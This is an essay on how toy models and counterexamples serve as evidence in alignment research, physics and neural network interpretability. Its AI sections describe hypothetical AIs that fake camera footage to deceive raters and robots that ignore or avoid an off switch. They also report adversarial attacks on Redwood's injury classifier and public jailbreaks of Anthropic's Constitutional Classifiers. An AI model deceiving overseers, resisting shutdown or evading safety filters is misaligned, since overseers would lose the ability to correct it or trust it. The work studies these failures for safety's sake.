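Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases his research process on counterexamples. He looks for a training method that can compete with ordinary ones and for which he can't think of any plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He proposes a method, thinks of a story in which it fails, tries to repair the method, and starts again. One plausible story is enough to reject a method, so he can consider many ideas without training anything.

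One of Christiano's starting points is an AI that predicts what its cameras would show if it followed a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan it expects them to rate highest. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras through steps people can't recognise as dangerous, and then shows the raters fake footage. The fake footage can look better than any real future, so this plan gets the best rating.

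A natural fix is to train AI assistants to point out consequences the raters have missed. In Christiano's next story, the AI found its model of the world through an enormous search that nobody can split into pieces for the assistants. The AI can predict events the cameras don't show, such as what a computer in another room is doing, but the assistants can't access those predictions.

He then considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand with help. He imagined a counterexample in which an AI simulates the world atom by atom. People might understand the rules for atoms, but the search wouldn't favor models that also explain how atoms relate to things people care about, since the explanation wouldn't improve the predictions.

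This last story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano replaced the atoms with a coarser model that people would still find alien, and the same problem came back. He had found the mistake by adding detail to the story, which he recommends doing whenever it's unclear if a story is plausible.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. He didn't think such a method would come with a proof of safety. At best, it would be supported by convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, but experiments might still reveal one.

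### From simple systems to complicated ones

The AI systems in these stories think in very simple ways, for instance by drawing conclusions from a fixed list of axioms. Real neural networks don't work like this, but Christiano argues that a method which fails on simple thinking will probably fail on complicated thinking too, because he has seen no alignment method that needs complexity to work.

He accepts that a bigger and messier network is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand. But it is less likely that *every* part has it. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of understanding each part of a network, independently of the others. They will understand all of a five-part network 59 per cent of the time, but all of a fifty-part network only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

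Toy failures are usually worth taking seriously, but there are exceptions. A method that relies on an AI understanding written instructions will fail on a model too weak to read them, and that failure isn't evidence about how the method would work on stronger models. Christiano avoids this problem by imagining systems that are simple *and* very capable, and by rejecting any story in which the AI fails because it is too weak. Experimenters rarely have that option, since the small networks they can study are usually simple and weak.

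Christiano also accepts that a method might work on simple thinking but fail on complicated thinking. If so, he would start with the simple cases and then move on to the complicated ones.

### The off-switch game

Research on whether an AI would let people switch it off has followed a similar pattern of proposal and counterexample. A robot with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, as in one of Turner's test worlds. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the robot unsure of what its human wants, so that it treats the human's decisions as evidence.

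In their game, the robot has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The robot tries to get the best result for the human but doesn't know U.

Suppose it thinks U is 10 with a probability of 60 per cent and −10 with a probability of 40 per cent. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore does better by 4 points if it leaves the switch alone. In general, with a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

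Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term compares waiting with the robot switching itself off, and the second compares waiting with acting at once. In the example, they are 6 and 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

The result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the human in the example chose wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 2, the same as acting at once. If the human made mistakes more often than that, the robot would do better to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the human is sometimes correct. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because it couldn't then pick out useful plans.

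Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs. They left the case where the robot's model is wrong to future work.

### Carey's reply

Carey (2017) examined that case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without being told what that reward is.

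In Carey's game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Because of a programming error, 10 per cent of robots calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

A faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 points from the risky action. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. It is still uncertain about θ, but neither value would make it choose the safe action. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 points. These losses lower the average by 2.5 points per game, so even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the overall average would be −0.6.

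Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because a faulty robot expects to earn more by carrying on. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. Working robots then earn 1 point and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the place where the switch works, a faulty robot will take it, and the average is a loss again.

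Carey tried to repair this by changing the reward for shutting down. A large reward made every robot shut down, including the working ones, so the human gained nothing. He also tried a simple version of utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's idea of giving a robot the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but not when it left the robot slightly better off, as it might if the robot could use the switch's parts for something else.

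The off-switch theorem is still true, because it assumes a robot with correct beliefs about how much the plan might be worth, which Carey's faulty robots don't have. Carey refuted the broader claim that uncertainty about its goal is enough to make a robot accept correction. That claim matters because people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. He recommended a small, simple shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system had large errors, and thought researchers could probably describe such a system within CIRL.

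Some of his result depends on the numbers he chose. If the bad outcome took away 20 points instead of 50, faulty robots would reduce the score by only 1 point per game on average, and the human could come out ahead without any switch. But a faulty robot would still ignore an order to shut down. The game is therefore much better evidence that such robots can ignore orders than of how much harm they would do.

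### Tao's averaged fluid

A toy counterexample can also rule out a whole class of proofs, as Selberg's set did for sieves. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The alternative is that it can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, writes the equations in the form

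∂ₜu = Δu + B(u, u)

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, and the left-hand side is how fast that velocity changes. Δu is the effect of viscosity, which smooths the flow. B(u, u) describes how the fluid carries itself along. It can move energy from large eddies to small ones but can't create or destroy it, so the energy at any later time plus the energy lost to viscosity equals the starting energy.

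Some mathematicians had tried to use this energy rule and general bounds on the size of B to prove that flows stay smooth. Tao replaced B with an average over rotated, rescaled and filtered versions of itself. The new equation obeys the same energy rule and essentially the same bounds, but he proved that some flows that start smooth blow up under it. A proof that used only the energy rule and the bounds would also show that these flows stay smooth, so no such proof can be valid.

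A flow can blow up only if its energy reaches ever smaller eddies before viscosity removes it. In an earlier, simpler model, energy began to leave eddies of each size before it had all arrived, so it spread across sizes and viscosity prevented blowup. Tao's equation includes a kind of circuit that holds the energy back until most of it has arrived, then passes it on abruptly. Each time the eddies halve in size, the transfer time falls by a factor of nearly 6, while the time viscosity takes to remove the energy falls by a factor of only 4. Viscosity therefore removes a smaller share of the energy at each step, and the infinitely many steps take only a finite time in total.

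Tao admits that his construction is "rather artificial", since it keeps only a carefully chosen set of the original interactions. This doesn't weaken his argument about proofs, because a proof based only on the energy rule and the bounds would have to cover artificial equations too. The artificiality would be a serious objection if he were predicting how water behaves. He also emphasises that the barrier doesn't rule out proofs that use finer details of the true equations, and names existing partial results that do so.

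Toy models were a poor guide to whether real flows stay smooth. Tao describes three earlier models that obeyed an energy rule. Mathematicians had proved that flows in these models stay smooth in three dimensions, and there was substantial evidence of blow-up only in five or more. In *Finite time blow up for a model of incompressible Navier-Stokes Equations*, Jin and Zhou (2018) proved blow-up for another very simple model, again only in five or more dimensions. Anyone who had counted toy models would have had some reason to expect real three-dimensional flows to stay smooth.

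In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of blow-up in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the result is for a fluid under a smooth external force, whereas Tao's barrier concerns fluids with no such force. A team led by Anders Hansen later found that the computer-checked proof doesn't match the written one, but Hansen thinks the computer-checked version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

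In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a blow-up without any external force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on, and no outsider had reported confirming that their code correctly represents the real problem. If the claim holds, Tao's artificial equation was closer to the true one in this respect than the models that stayed smooth.

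### When the result depends on the toy

A toy counterexample is misleading when the failure depends on something that only the toy has. Christiano's atom-by-atom simulator would have been a poor reason to reject a method if the problem had occurred only in simulations that model individual atoms. Researchers can check for this by removing the suspicious feature and seeing whether the method still fails.

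Toy successes can mislead in the same way. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Armstrong gives a similar warning about toy models of ontology change, the switch between models of the world that caused trouble for the diamond-making machine. The old description of diamond in terms of carbon atoms translates almost exactly into the new one in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons, which could mislead researchers into thinking that a general method for finding such translations would solve the whole problem.

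But a concept such as human dignity may have no exact translation. For example, if a machine discovered that it could copy a person's mind, its old concept might not determine whether each copy has dignity, and someone would have to decide how to extend it. A method that works perfectly for diamond could therefore leave the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a well-known attempt to get evidence for a method from a toy setting. They did the work at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and credit Christiano with proposing it. Their system had to read three sentences of a story and add one more in which no character was injured. An injury stood in for a catastrophe, so even one failure was unacceptable.

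One language model wrote sentences, and a second, the classifier, estimated the chance that each one contained an injury. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold. The researchers first trained the classifier on labelled examples based on fan fiction. They then used adversarial training, which means looking for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them.

Contractors wrote sentences that described injuries but got low scores. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased these sentences to produce more attacks. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements.

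The researchers set the threshold at about 0.2 per cent, strict enough that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, since people who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones about half the time.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
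| Average time to find an attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find an attack without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time it took to beat the classifier, but it didn't change the number of ordinary failures in the random sample. That sample had only two misses before adversarial training, so it could hardly have shown an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to the strict threshold, which worked just as well without adversarial training.

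Most of the contractors' later attacks were borderline. In one, a character reaches the afterlife and sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. The researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay about the project, quotes a passage in which two people talk gently in a garden, then a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly while reciting what seems to be an advertisement for patrol boats. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1 per cent.

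According to the essay, Redwood admitted that it had failed to build an unbeatable classifier and suggested several reasons. It had retrained the classifier only a few times. It had also asked contractors for the lowest possible scores, which encouraged them to write barely violent sentences. The classifier may also have been too weak to understand some of the stories. In one, a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the added sentence says only that the timer ran out. Redwood later acknowledged that its original announcement had been too positive about fairly weak results.

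The project therefore didn't show that adversarial training can't work, because a better attempt might have succeeded. Ziegler suggested a less ambitious next project, such as training a classifier to tell whether a string of brackets balances. A computer can check whether the brackets balance, so researchers could find out whether adversarial training removes the last few failures without arguing about what counts as an injury. But this task leaves out a realistic part of the problem, since people may disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

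In 2025 Anthropic published tests of a similar design in a setting much closer to real use. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen chatbot conversations for dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused many harmless requests.

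A revised version refused far fewer harmless requests and cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack it. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filter was much better than none, but thousands of hours of testing on the prototype had not shown that the revised version was unbeatable.

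### What makes a toy success count for more

Success in a toy setting is stronger evidence for a method if a bad method would probably have failed the same test. Suppose 20 per cent of proposed methods would work on the full problem, and 95 per cent of those pass a toy test. If 80 per cent of the bad methods also pass, a pass raises the chance that a method will work on the full problem only from 20 to 23 per cent. If just 10 per cent of the bad methods pass, it raises the chance to 70 per cent. Nobody has such figures for alignment methods, but researchers can still look for tests that a bad method would probably fail.

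It helps to predict the result before running the test. Redwood had set out to build a classifier that nobody could beat. Without that target, doubling the time attacks took might have looked like a success, but readers could see that the classifier had fallen short. A prediction is more useful if it names the measure, because attack times improved but results on the random sample didn't.

Researchers also need a strong baseline, which is a good, simpler method to compare against. The sparse autoencoders in the harmful-request experiment looked less useful once the DeepMind team compared them with ordinary linear probes. Ziegler and colleagues made their comparison fairer by training every classifier on the same number of examples. They removed an ordinary example whenever they added an attack, so a later classifier couldn't do better just because it had more data.

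A result is also stronger if people have tried hard to break the method. They should have different ideas about how to break it, since Redwood's researchers found worse failures than the contractors had with the same tool. Redwood also hid from the contractors which classifier they were attacking, so their expectations couldn't affect how hard they tried.

Finally, researchers can vary the setting. The original analysis of the off-switch game handled humans who make mistakes by assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human's errors follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises these assumptions as typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as a product of the bell-curve assumption. But the 2017 analysis takes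 the robot's beliefs as given, and Carey's robots cause harm because their beliefs are wrong.

The same applies to experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one or researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave. Variations are most informative when they change something the method relies on. The team would learn more about its method by adding one lamp to the crate-carrying robot's board than by moving the walls a hundred times.

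## Why toy models work in physics: universality and renormalization

The Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 as a toy model of magnets, accurately predicts how the difference in density between liquid water and steam vanishes as water approaches its critical temperature and pressure. Nothing in the model resembles a water molecule. Physicists can explain why it works anyway, and they can use the explanation to tell which of its predictions to trust.

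### The Ising model and the critical point

The model is a regular grid with a "spin" at each point. Each spin sᵢ is either +1 or −1, for up or down, and the energy of an arrangement of spins is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − H Σ sᵢ

The first sum covers pairs of neighbours, so each pair that agrees lowers the energy by J. The second covers all the spins, and H is an outside magnetic field, which we can set to zero. An arrangement's probability is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature in units of energy. Neighbours are therefore less likely to agree at higher temperatures. The probabilities depend on the ratio K = J/T, called the coupling, which is large when the grid is cold.

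On a cold grid in two or three dimensions, most spins point the same way. As the grid warms, this majority shrinks until it disappears at the critical temperature, Tc.

Fluids have a critical point too. If +1 marks a point occupied by a molecule and −1 marks an empty one, the same formula describes a crude fluid whose molecules attract their neighbours. Mostly +1 spins then represent a liquid, and mostly −1 spins a vapour. In carbon dioxide, the liquid and the vapour become indistinguishable at about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres. Thomas Andrews discovered this critical point in the nineteenth century, and about thirty years later Pierre Curie noticed the similarity to magnets, according to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002).

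Close to the critical point, many quantities follow power laws. If t is the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of Tc, then

magnetization ∝ t^β, susceptibility ∝ t^(−γ), correlation length ∝ t^(−ν)

The powers β, γ and ν are critical exponents. Magnetization is the size of the majority just below Tc, and its counterpart in a fluid is the difference in density between liquid and vapour. Susceptibility is how strongly the spins respond to a weak outside field, and its counterpart is compressibility, a fluid's response to pressure. The correlation length is roughly the size of the largest patches of matching spins or similar density. It grows without limit at the critical point, where the patches in carbon dioxide become large enough to scatter light and turn the fluid milky.

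### Theory and measurement

Pelissetto and Vicari collected dozens of measured exponents. The table compares some of them with the values from the three-dimensional Ising model and from mean-field theory, an older and simpler approach.

| | β | γ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | 0.3265 | 1.2372 | 0.6301 |
| Fluids (liquid and vapour) | 0.327 ± 0.002 | 1.233 ± 0.010 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
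| A mixture of liquids | 0.327 ± 0.003 | 1.25 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.02 |
| Magnets with one preferred axis | 0.331 ± 0.006 | 1.25 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.01 |

Some experiments agree less well. One measurement on a fluid gave a β of 0.341 ± 0.002. But nearly all the results are close to the Ising values and far from the mean-field values.

Nobody has solved the three-dimensional Ising model exactly, so its exponents come from simulations and other numerical methods. In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) used consistency conditions that any system at such a critical point must satisfy. They calculated the exponent ν as 0.62997097, with an uncertainty of about two parts in ten million, which is far more precise than any experiment on a fluid or a magnet.

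Mean-field theory replaces each spin's neighbours with their average. If each spin has z neighbours and the average spin is m, this gives m = tanh(Kzm), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. The equation has a non-zero solution only if Kz is more than 1, so mean-field theory predicts a critical point. But it is wrong about how fast the magnetization falls near that point. If a magnet comes a thousand times closer to its critical temperature, the magnetization should fall by a factor of about 32 according to mean-field theory and 9.5 according to the Ising model.

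The Ising model and mean-field theory both leave out nearly everything about real materials. Mean-field theory also leaves out fluctuations, the patches in which spins depart from the average together. Near the critical point, these patches occur at every size and dominate the behaviour, so mean-field theory omits the central difficulty. The Ising model includes that difficulty, which is why the model is so hard to solve.

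### Renormalization step by step

In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested studying a critical point by repeatedly zooming out, and in 1971 Kenneth Wilson developed the idea into a general method, the renormalization group. One version goes as follows:

1. Divide the grid into blocks, for example cubes of eight spins.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that follows the majority, and toss a coin if there is a tie.
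3. Work out what couplings between the new spins would produce the same large-scale patterns.
4. Shrink all lengths so that the new grid has the same spacing as the old one, and start again.

*Introduction to renormalization* explains that the rescaling in the last step makes the new grid comparable with the old one. The material and its temperature are the same, but in the new description the correlation length covers half as many grid spacings and the couplings have new values. A physicist can follow how the couplings change from round to round without tracking individual spins.

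### A chain of spins

The calculation is exact for a one-dimensional chain. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) uses a variant by Michael Nauenberg that removes every second spin instead of forming blocks.

Consider three spins in a row. A pair that agrees contributes a factor of e^K to the probability, and a pair that disagrees contributes e^(−K). If the outer spins agree, the middle one either agrees with both or disagrees with both, so the two possibilities add up to e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If the outer spins disagree, the middle one always agrees with one and disagrees with the other, and the two possibilities add up to 2. Removing the middle spin therefore leaves the outer spins with a preference for agreement. A direct coupling K′ between them would produce the same preference if

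e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2

This simplifies to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

For any finite K, tanh K is less than 1, so squaring it makes it smaller. If K starts at 1, tanh K is 0.76 and its square is 0.58, which gives a new coupling of about 0.66. The next three rounds give 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. The remaining spins, which were 16 places apart in the original chain, hardly influence each other.

A colder chain only takes longer to reach this state. If K starts at 10, it falls by about 0.35 a round and takes nearly 30 rounds to get there. Spins in that chain tend to agree over hundreds of millions of places, but the agreement still fades at longer distances. A chain therefore has no phase transition above zero temperature.

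*From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a quantum mechanics course, gives a physical reason for this. In a one-dimensional chain, flipping every spin to the right of some point breaks only one agreement between neighbors, so it takes the same energy however long the chain is. A long chain has so many places for such a break that breaks occur at any temperature above zero and destroy the order. On a two-dimensional grid, the boundary of a flipped region gets longer as the region grows, so larger flips require more energy and order can persist.

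Mean-field theory fails badly on the chain. Each spin has two neighbours, so the theory predicts magnetization whenever K is more than ½. It gives an average spin of 0.96 at K = 1, but the correct value is 0.

The chain can also mislead people about higher dimensions. Ernst Ising, Lenz's student, solved it in the 1920s and found that it has no phase transition, then wrongly argued that the three-dimensional model has none either.

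### Which details fade

Removing a spin from a square grid is harder. The spin has four neighbours, and removing it links all four, including pairs that had no direct coupling before. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) describes this growth in the number of interactions as typical of the method. Physicists therefore have to track many couplings at once and usually have to approximate.

If we treat each coupling as a coordinate, a material at a given temperature is a point in a space of possible systems, and each round moves that point. Above the critical temperature, the point moves towards complete disorder, as it does for the chain, and below it, towards complete order. Exactly at the critical temperature, the point instead approaches a fixed point, where the couplings no longer change because the system looks the same at every scale.

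Near this fixed point, some differences between systems grow from round to round and others shrink. In the three-dimensional Ising model without an external magnetic field, the only important difference that grows is the distance from the critical temperature. Using exponents that Pelissetto and Vicari report, we can calculate that each round of halving the resolution multiplies this distance by about 3. The other difference that fades most slowly shrinks to about 56 per cent of its previous size. After ten rounds, the distance has grown about 60,000-fold, while only 0.3 per cent of that other difference is left.

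This also shows where the exponent ν comes from. One round triples t and halves the correlation length, measured in grid spacings. If the correlation length is proportional to t^(−ν), then 3^ν must be 2, so ν is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. Physicists still have to find the factor of 3 by approximation or simulation. But the factor is a property of the fixed point, so every system that approaches the same fixed point has the same ν.

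Universality means that systems with different microscopic details share the same large-scale behaviour near a critical point. Systems that approach the same fixed point under renormalization form a universality class. For example, reversing every spin in a magnet gives an equally good magnet, but swapping molecules with empty space doesn't turn a real liquid into its vapour. At larger scales, that asymmetry fades even faster than the slowest-fading differences, so it slightly affects how a fluid approaches the critical point but doesn't change the critical exponents.

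### What the model can predict

Physicists can transfer a result from the Ising model to a real system if the two have the same dimension, the same symmetry, and forces of a similar range. "Symmetry" here mostly concerns the order parameter, the quantity that vanishes at the critical point. In the Ising class, the order parameter is a single number that can be positive or negative. Changing any of these conditions can change the exponents. In two dimensions, β is 0.125. In a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can point in any direction, it is about 0.37. If forces reach far enough, it is 0.5, as in mean-field theory.

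Even then, only universal quantities carry over, such as the exponents, certain ratios, and the shapes of some curves after rescaling. The critical temperature isn't universal. It is 2.27J for the Ising model on a square grid and 3.64J on a triangular grid, although the exponents are the same on both. So the model can't explain why water's critical temperature is 374 °C and carbon dioxide's is 31 °C. It also can't predict water's boiling point at sea level, which is far from the critical point. A fluid and a magnet in the same class can also recover from disturbances at different rates, because molecules have to travel, while spins can flip where they are.

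Ionic fluids show that it can be hard to tell which universality class a system belongs to. The electric force between ions has a long range, so researchers expected some of these fluids to have the mean-field exponents, and early experiments seemed to confirm this. Pelissetto and Vicari report a later consensus that all ionic fluids belong to the Ising class. Each ion attracts a cloud of opposite charge, which weakens its force at a distance, so the effective range is short. The Ising exponents may appear only extremely close to the critical point, in which case an experiment that stopped just short of that region would have measured the wrong ones.

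The theory also relies on an idealization, because perfectly sharp phase transitions exist only in infinite systems. In *Theories of Matter* (2010), Kadanoff explains that a finite grid cannot have one because its properties come from a finite sum of smooth terms. Real transitions are slightly rounded. The rounding is hard to see in a cubic centimetre of matter but obvious in a small simulation, so physicists simulate grids of several sizes and work out how the results change with size.

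### Minimal models and explanation

Philosophers disagree about how such a crude model can explain anything. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that a "minimal model" can help explain a pattern of behaviour because a separate argument shows that the details it leaves out don't matter, not because it accurately represents the important features of a real system.

Their main example is a lattice gas automaton, in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Real fluids have no such grid, but averages over many particles reproduce the flow of a fluid through a pipe, whose speed follows a parabola, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice think a full explanation has to answer three questions: why the features the systems share are necessary for this behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different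 systems have those features in common. They argue that renormalization answers all three, since it identifies the systems that reach the same fixed point and shows what they share. Here, the shared features are local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry.

Marc Lange raised three objections in 2015. First, if the model explains the fluid because both belong to one universality class, the fluid should also explain the model, yet scientists don't use messy real systems to explain simple models. Second, he argued that reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature the model and the fluid share, so the account is an example of the kind of explanation it was supposed to replace. Third, he doubted that an explanation has to answer all three questions. A symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

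Travis McKenna defends Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. He says they want to explain why many different systems behave alike, so neither the model nor any particular fluid is supposed to explain the other. He also argues that without renormalization, we couldn't know whether the match between the grid and a fluid was a coincidence, or how far to rely on it. In *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017), Batterman similarly describes universality as stability when details change, and says this stability needs its own explanation.

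*Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018), by Mark Povich, argues that renormalization can't answer the three questions by itself. The case of ionic fluids suggests that it isn't enough for prediction either, because researchers also had to find out that the force between ions has a short effective range.

Lange's second objection seems right to me on its face: dimension, symmetry and range are features that the Ising model and a fluid share.

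But Batterman and Rice are right that nobody could have picked out those features with confidence just by comparing the two systems. A carbon dioxide molecule and a spin on a grid differ in countless ways, and physicists needed the renormalization argument to show that most of these differences don't affect the exponents. Researchers who want to extend this reasoning to other subjects, including neural networks, need a comparable argument about which details don't matter.

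### Toy models without a supporting theory

Many well-known toy models lack such an argument. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from autonomous ones, which stand alone. They argue that embedded models can help us understand how something actually happens if certain conditions are met, and that important autonomous models are sometimes best read as showing only how it could happen.

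*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* lists Thomas Schelling's checkerboard among the autonomous models. Two kinds of counters occupy a board, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are the same kind. The board can become sharply divided even if every counter would stay put in a mixed area. Schelling's model refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice. It doesn't show that mild preferences caused segregation in Chicago, which would take evidence from the city itself, where laws, prices and mortgage lending also affected where people lived.

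The distinction isn't enough to decide how much to trust a particular model. Mean-field theory and the Ising model both belong to statistical physics, but mean-field theory gives the wrong critical exponents.

### The SYK model and black holes

The Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev (SYK) model is a physics toy whose relevance is still partly unproven. Subir Sachdev and Jinwu Ye introduced an early version in 1993 to study disordered magnets, and in 2015 Alexei Kitaev proposed a simpler version as a model of black holes. It consists of N quantum particles with no positions in space. Every group of four interacts with a randomly chosen strength:

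H = Σ Jᵢⱼₖₗ χᵢχⱼχₖχₗ

H is the total energy, each χ represents one particle, and each J is a random number. Although every particle interacts with all the others, physicists can calculate much of the model's behaviour when N is very large.

Two results connect the model with black holes. At low temperatures, the effects of a small disturbance grow at the fastest rate quantum theory is thought to allow, as they do in black holes. The equations for the model's low-energy behaviour also match those of a simplified theory of gravity with one dimension of space and one of time. That theory describes the region just outside certain black holes that carry nearly the greatest possible electric charge. Several other models with different interactions lead to the same low-energy equations, which closely resembles universality.

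The match covers only part of the model. Nobody has found a complete theory of gravity equivalent to SYK, and calculations suggest that such a theory would contain many fields that ordinary gravity lacks. Real black holes also exist in three spatial dimensions and probably have very little charge. SYK is therefore good evidence that an ordinary quantum system can share some properties with a black hole, but much weaker evidence about any black hole astronomers observe. Nobody can test SYK against real black holes as experimenters tested the Ising exponents, because the relevant quantum effects are far too small to measure.

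Simplifying SYK further led to an open dispute. In 2022 Daniel Jafferis, Maria Spiropulu and their colleagues used machine learning to reduce a small version from 210 interaction terms to five so that it could run on nine qubits of a Google quantum processor. They reported a signal consistent with information passing through a traversable wormhole in the matching theory of gravity. Bryce Kobrin, Thomas Schuster and Norman Yao replied in 2023 that the reduced model did not settle into thermal equilibrium as SYK does, and that its signal resembled SYK's only for the particles used in the machine-learning step. Jafferis and his colleagues disputed these criticisms. An ordinary computer could calculate everything the five-term model does, so the two sides were disagreeing about which properties of the larger model it had to keep.

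## Whether small neural networks can stand in for large ones

Before physicists apply the Ising model's critical exponents to a fluid, they can check that both have the same dimension, symmetry and range of forces. Nobody has a comparable list of properties to check for neural networks, so a researcher who finds something in a tiny network has to look for it in large ones too. Researchers have done this in some detail for two toy models, one of how networks store concepts and one of how they add numbers.

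### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest example, a network is trained to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover all five.

The result depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how often each is absent. If they are usually present, the network stores the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

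Sparsity matters because the network can misread features that are present together. Suppose the pentagon's five arrows are 1 unit long, 72 degrees apart and numbered in order. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. The network sets negative readings to zero, and can remove the 0.31s by subtracting that much from every reading. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62.

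If each of the five features is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 8 per cent of cases, so storing all five is worth the occasional mistake. If each were present half the time, two or more would coincide in 81 per cent of cases.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in some networks, but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers later built sparse autoencoders to undo superposition in language models, with the mixed results already described.

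### A prediction about width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a larger version of the toy model to explain why bigger language models have lower loss, the prediction error that training minimizes. They varied the network's width m (its number of dimensions) and used a training setting to control how much superposition it had.

With little superposition, a network stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how common the ignored features are. If the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and α is greater than 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1).

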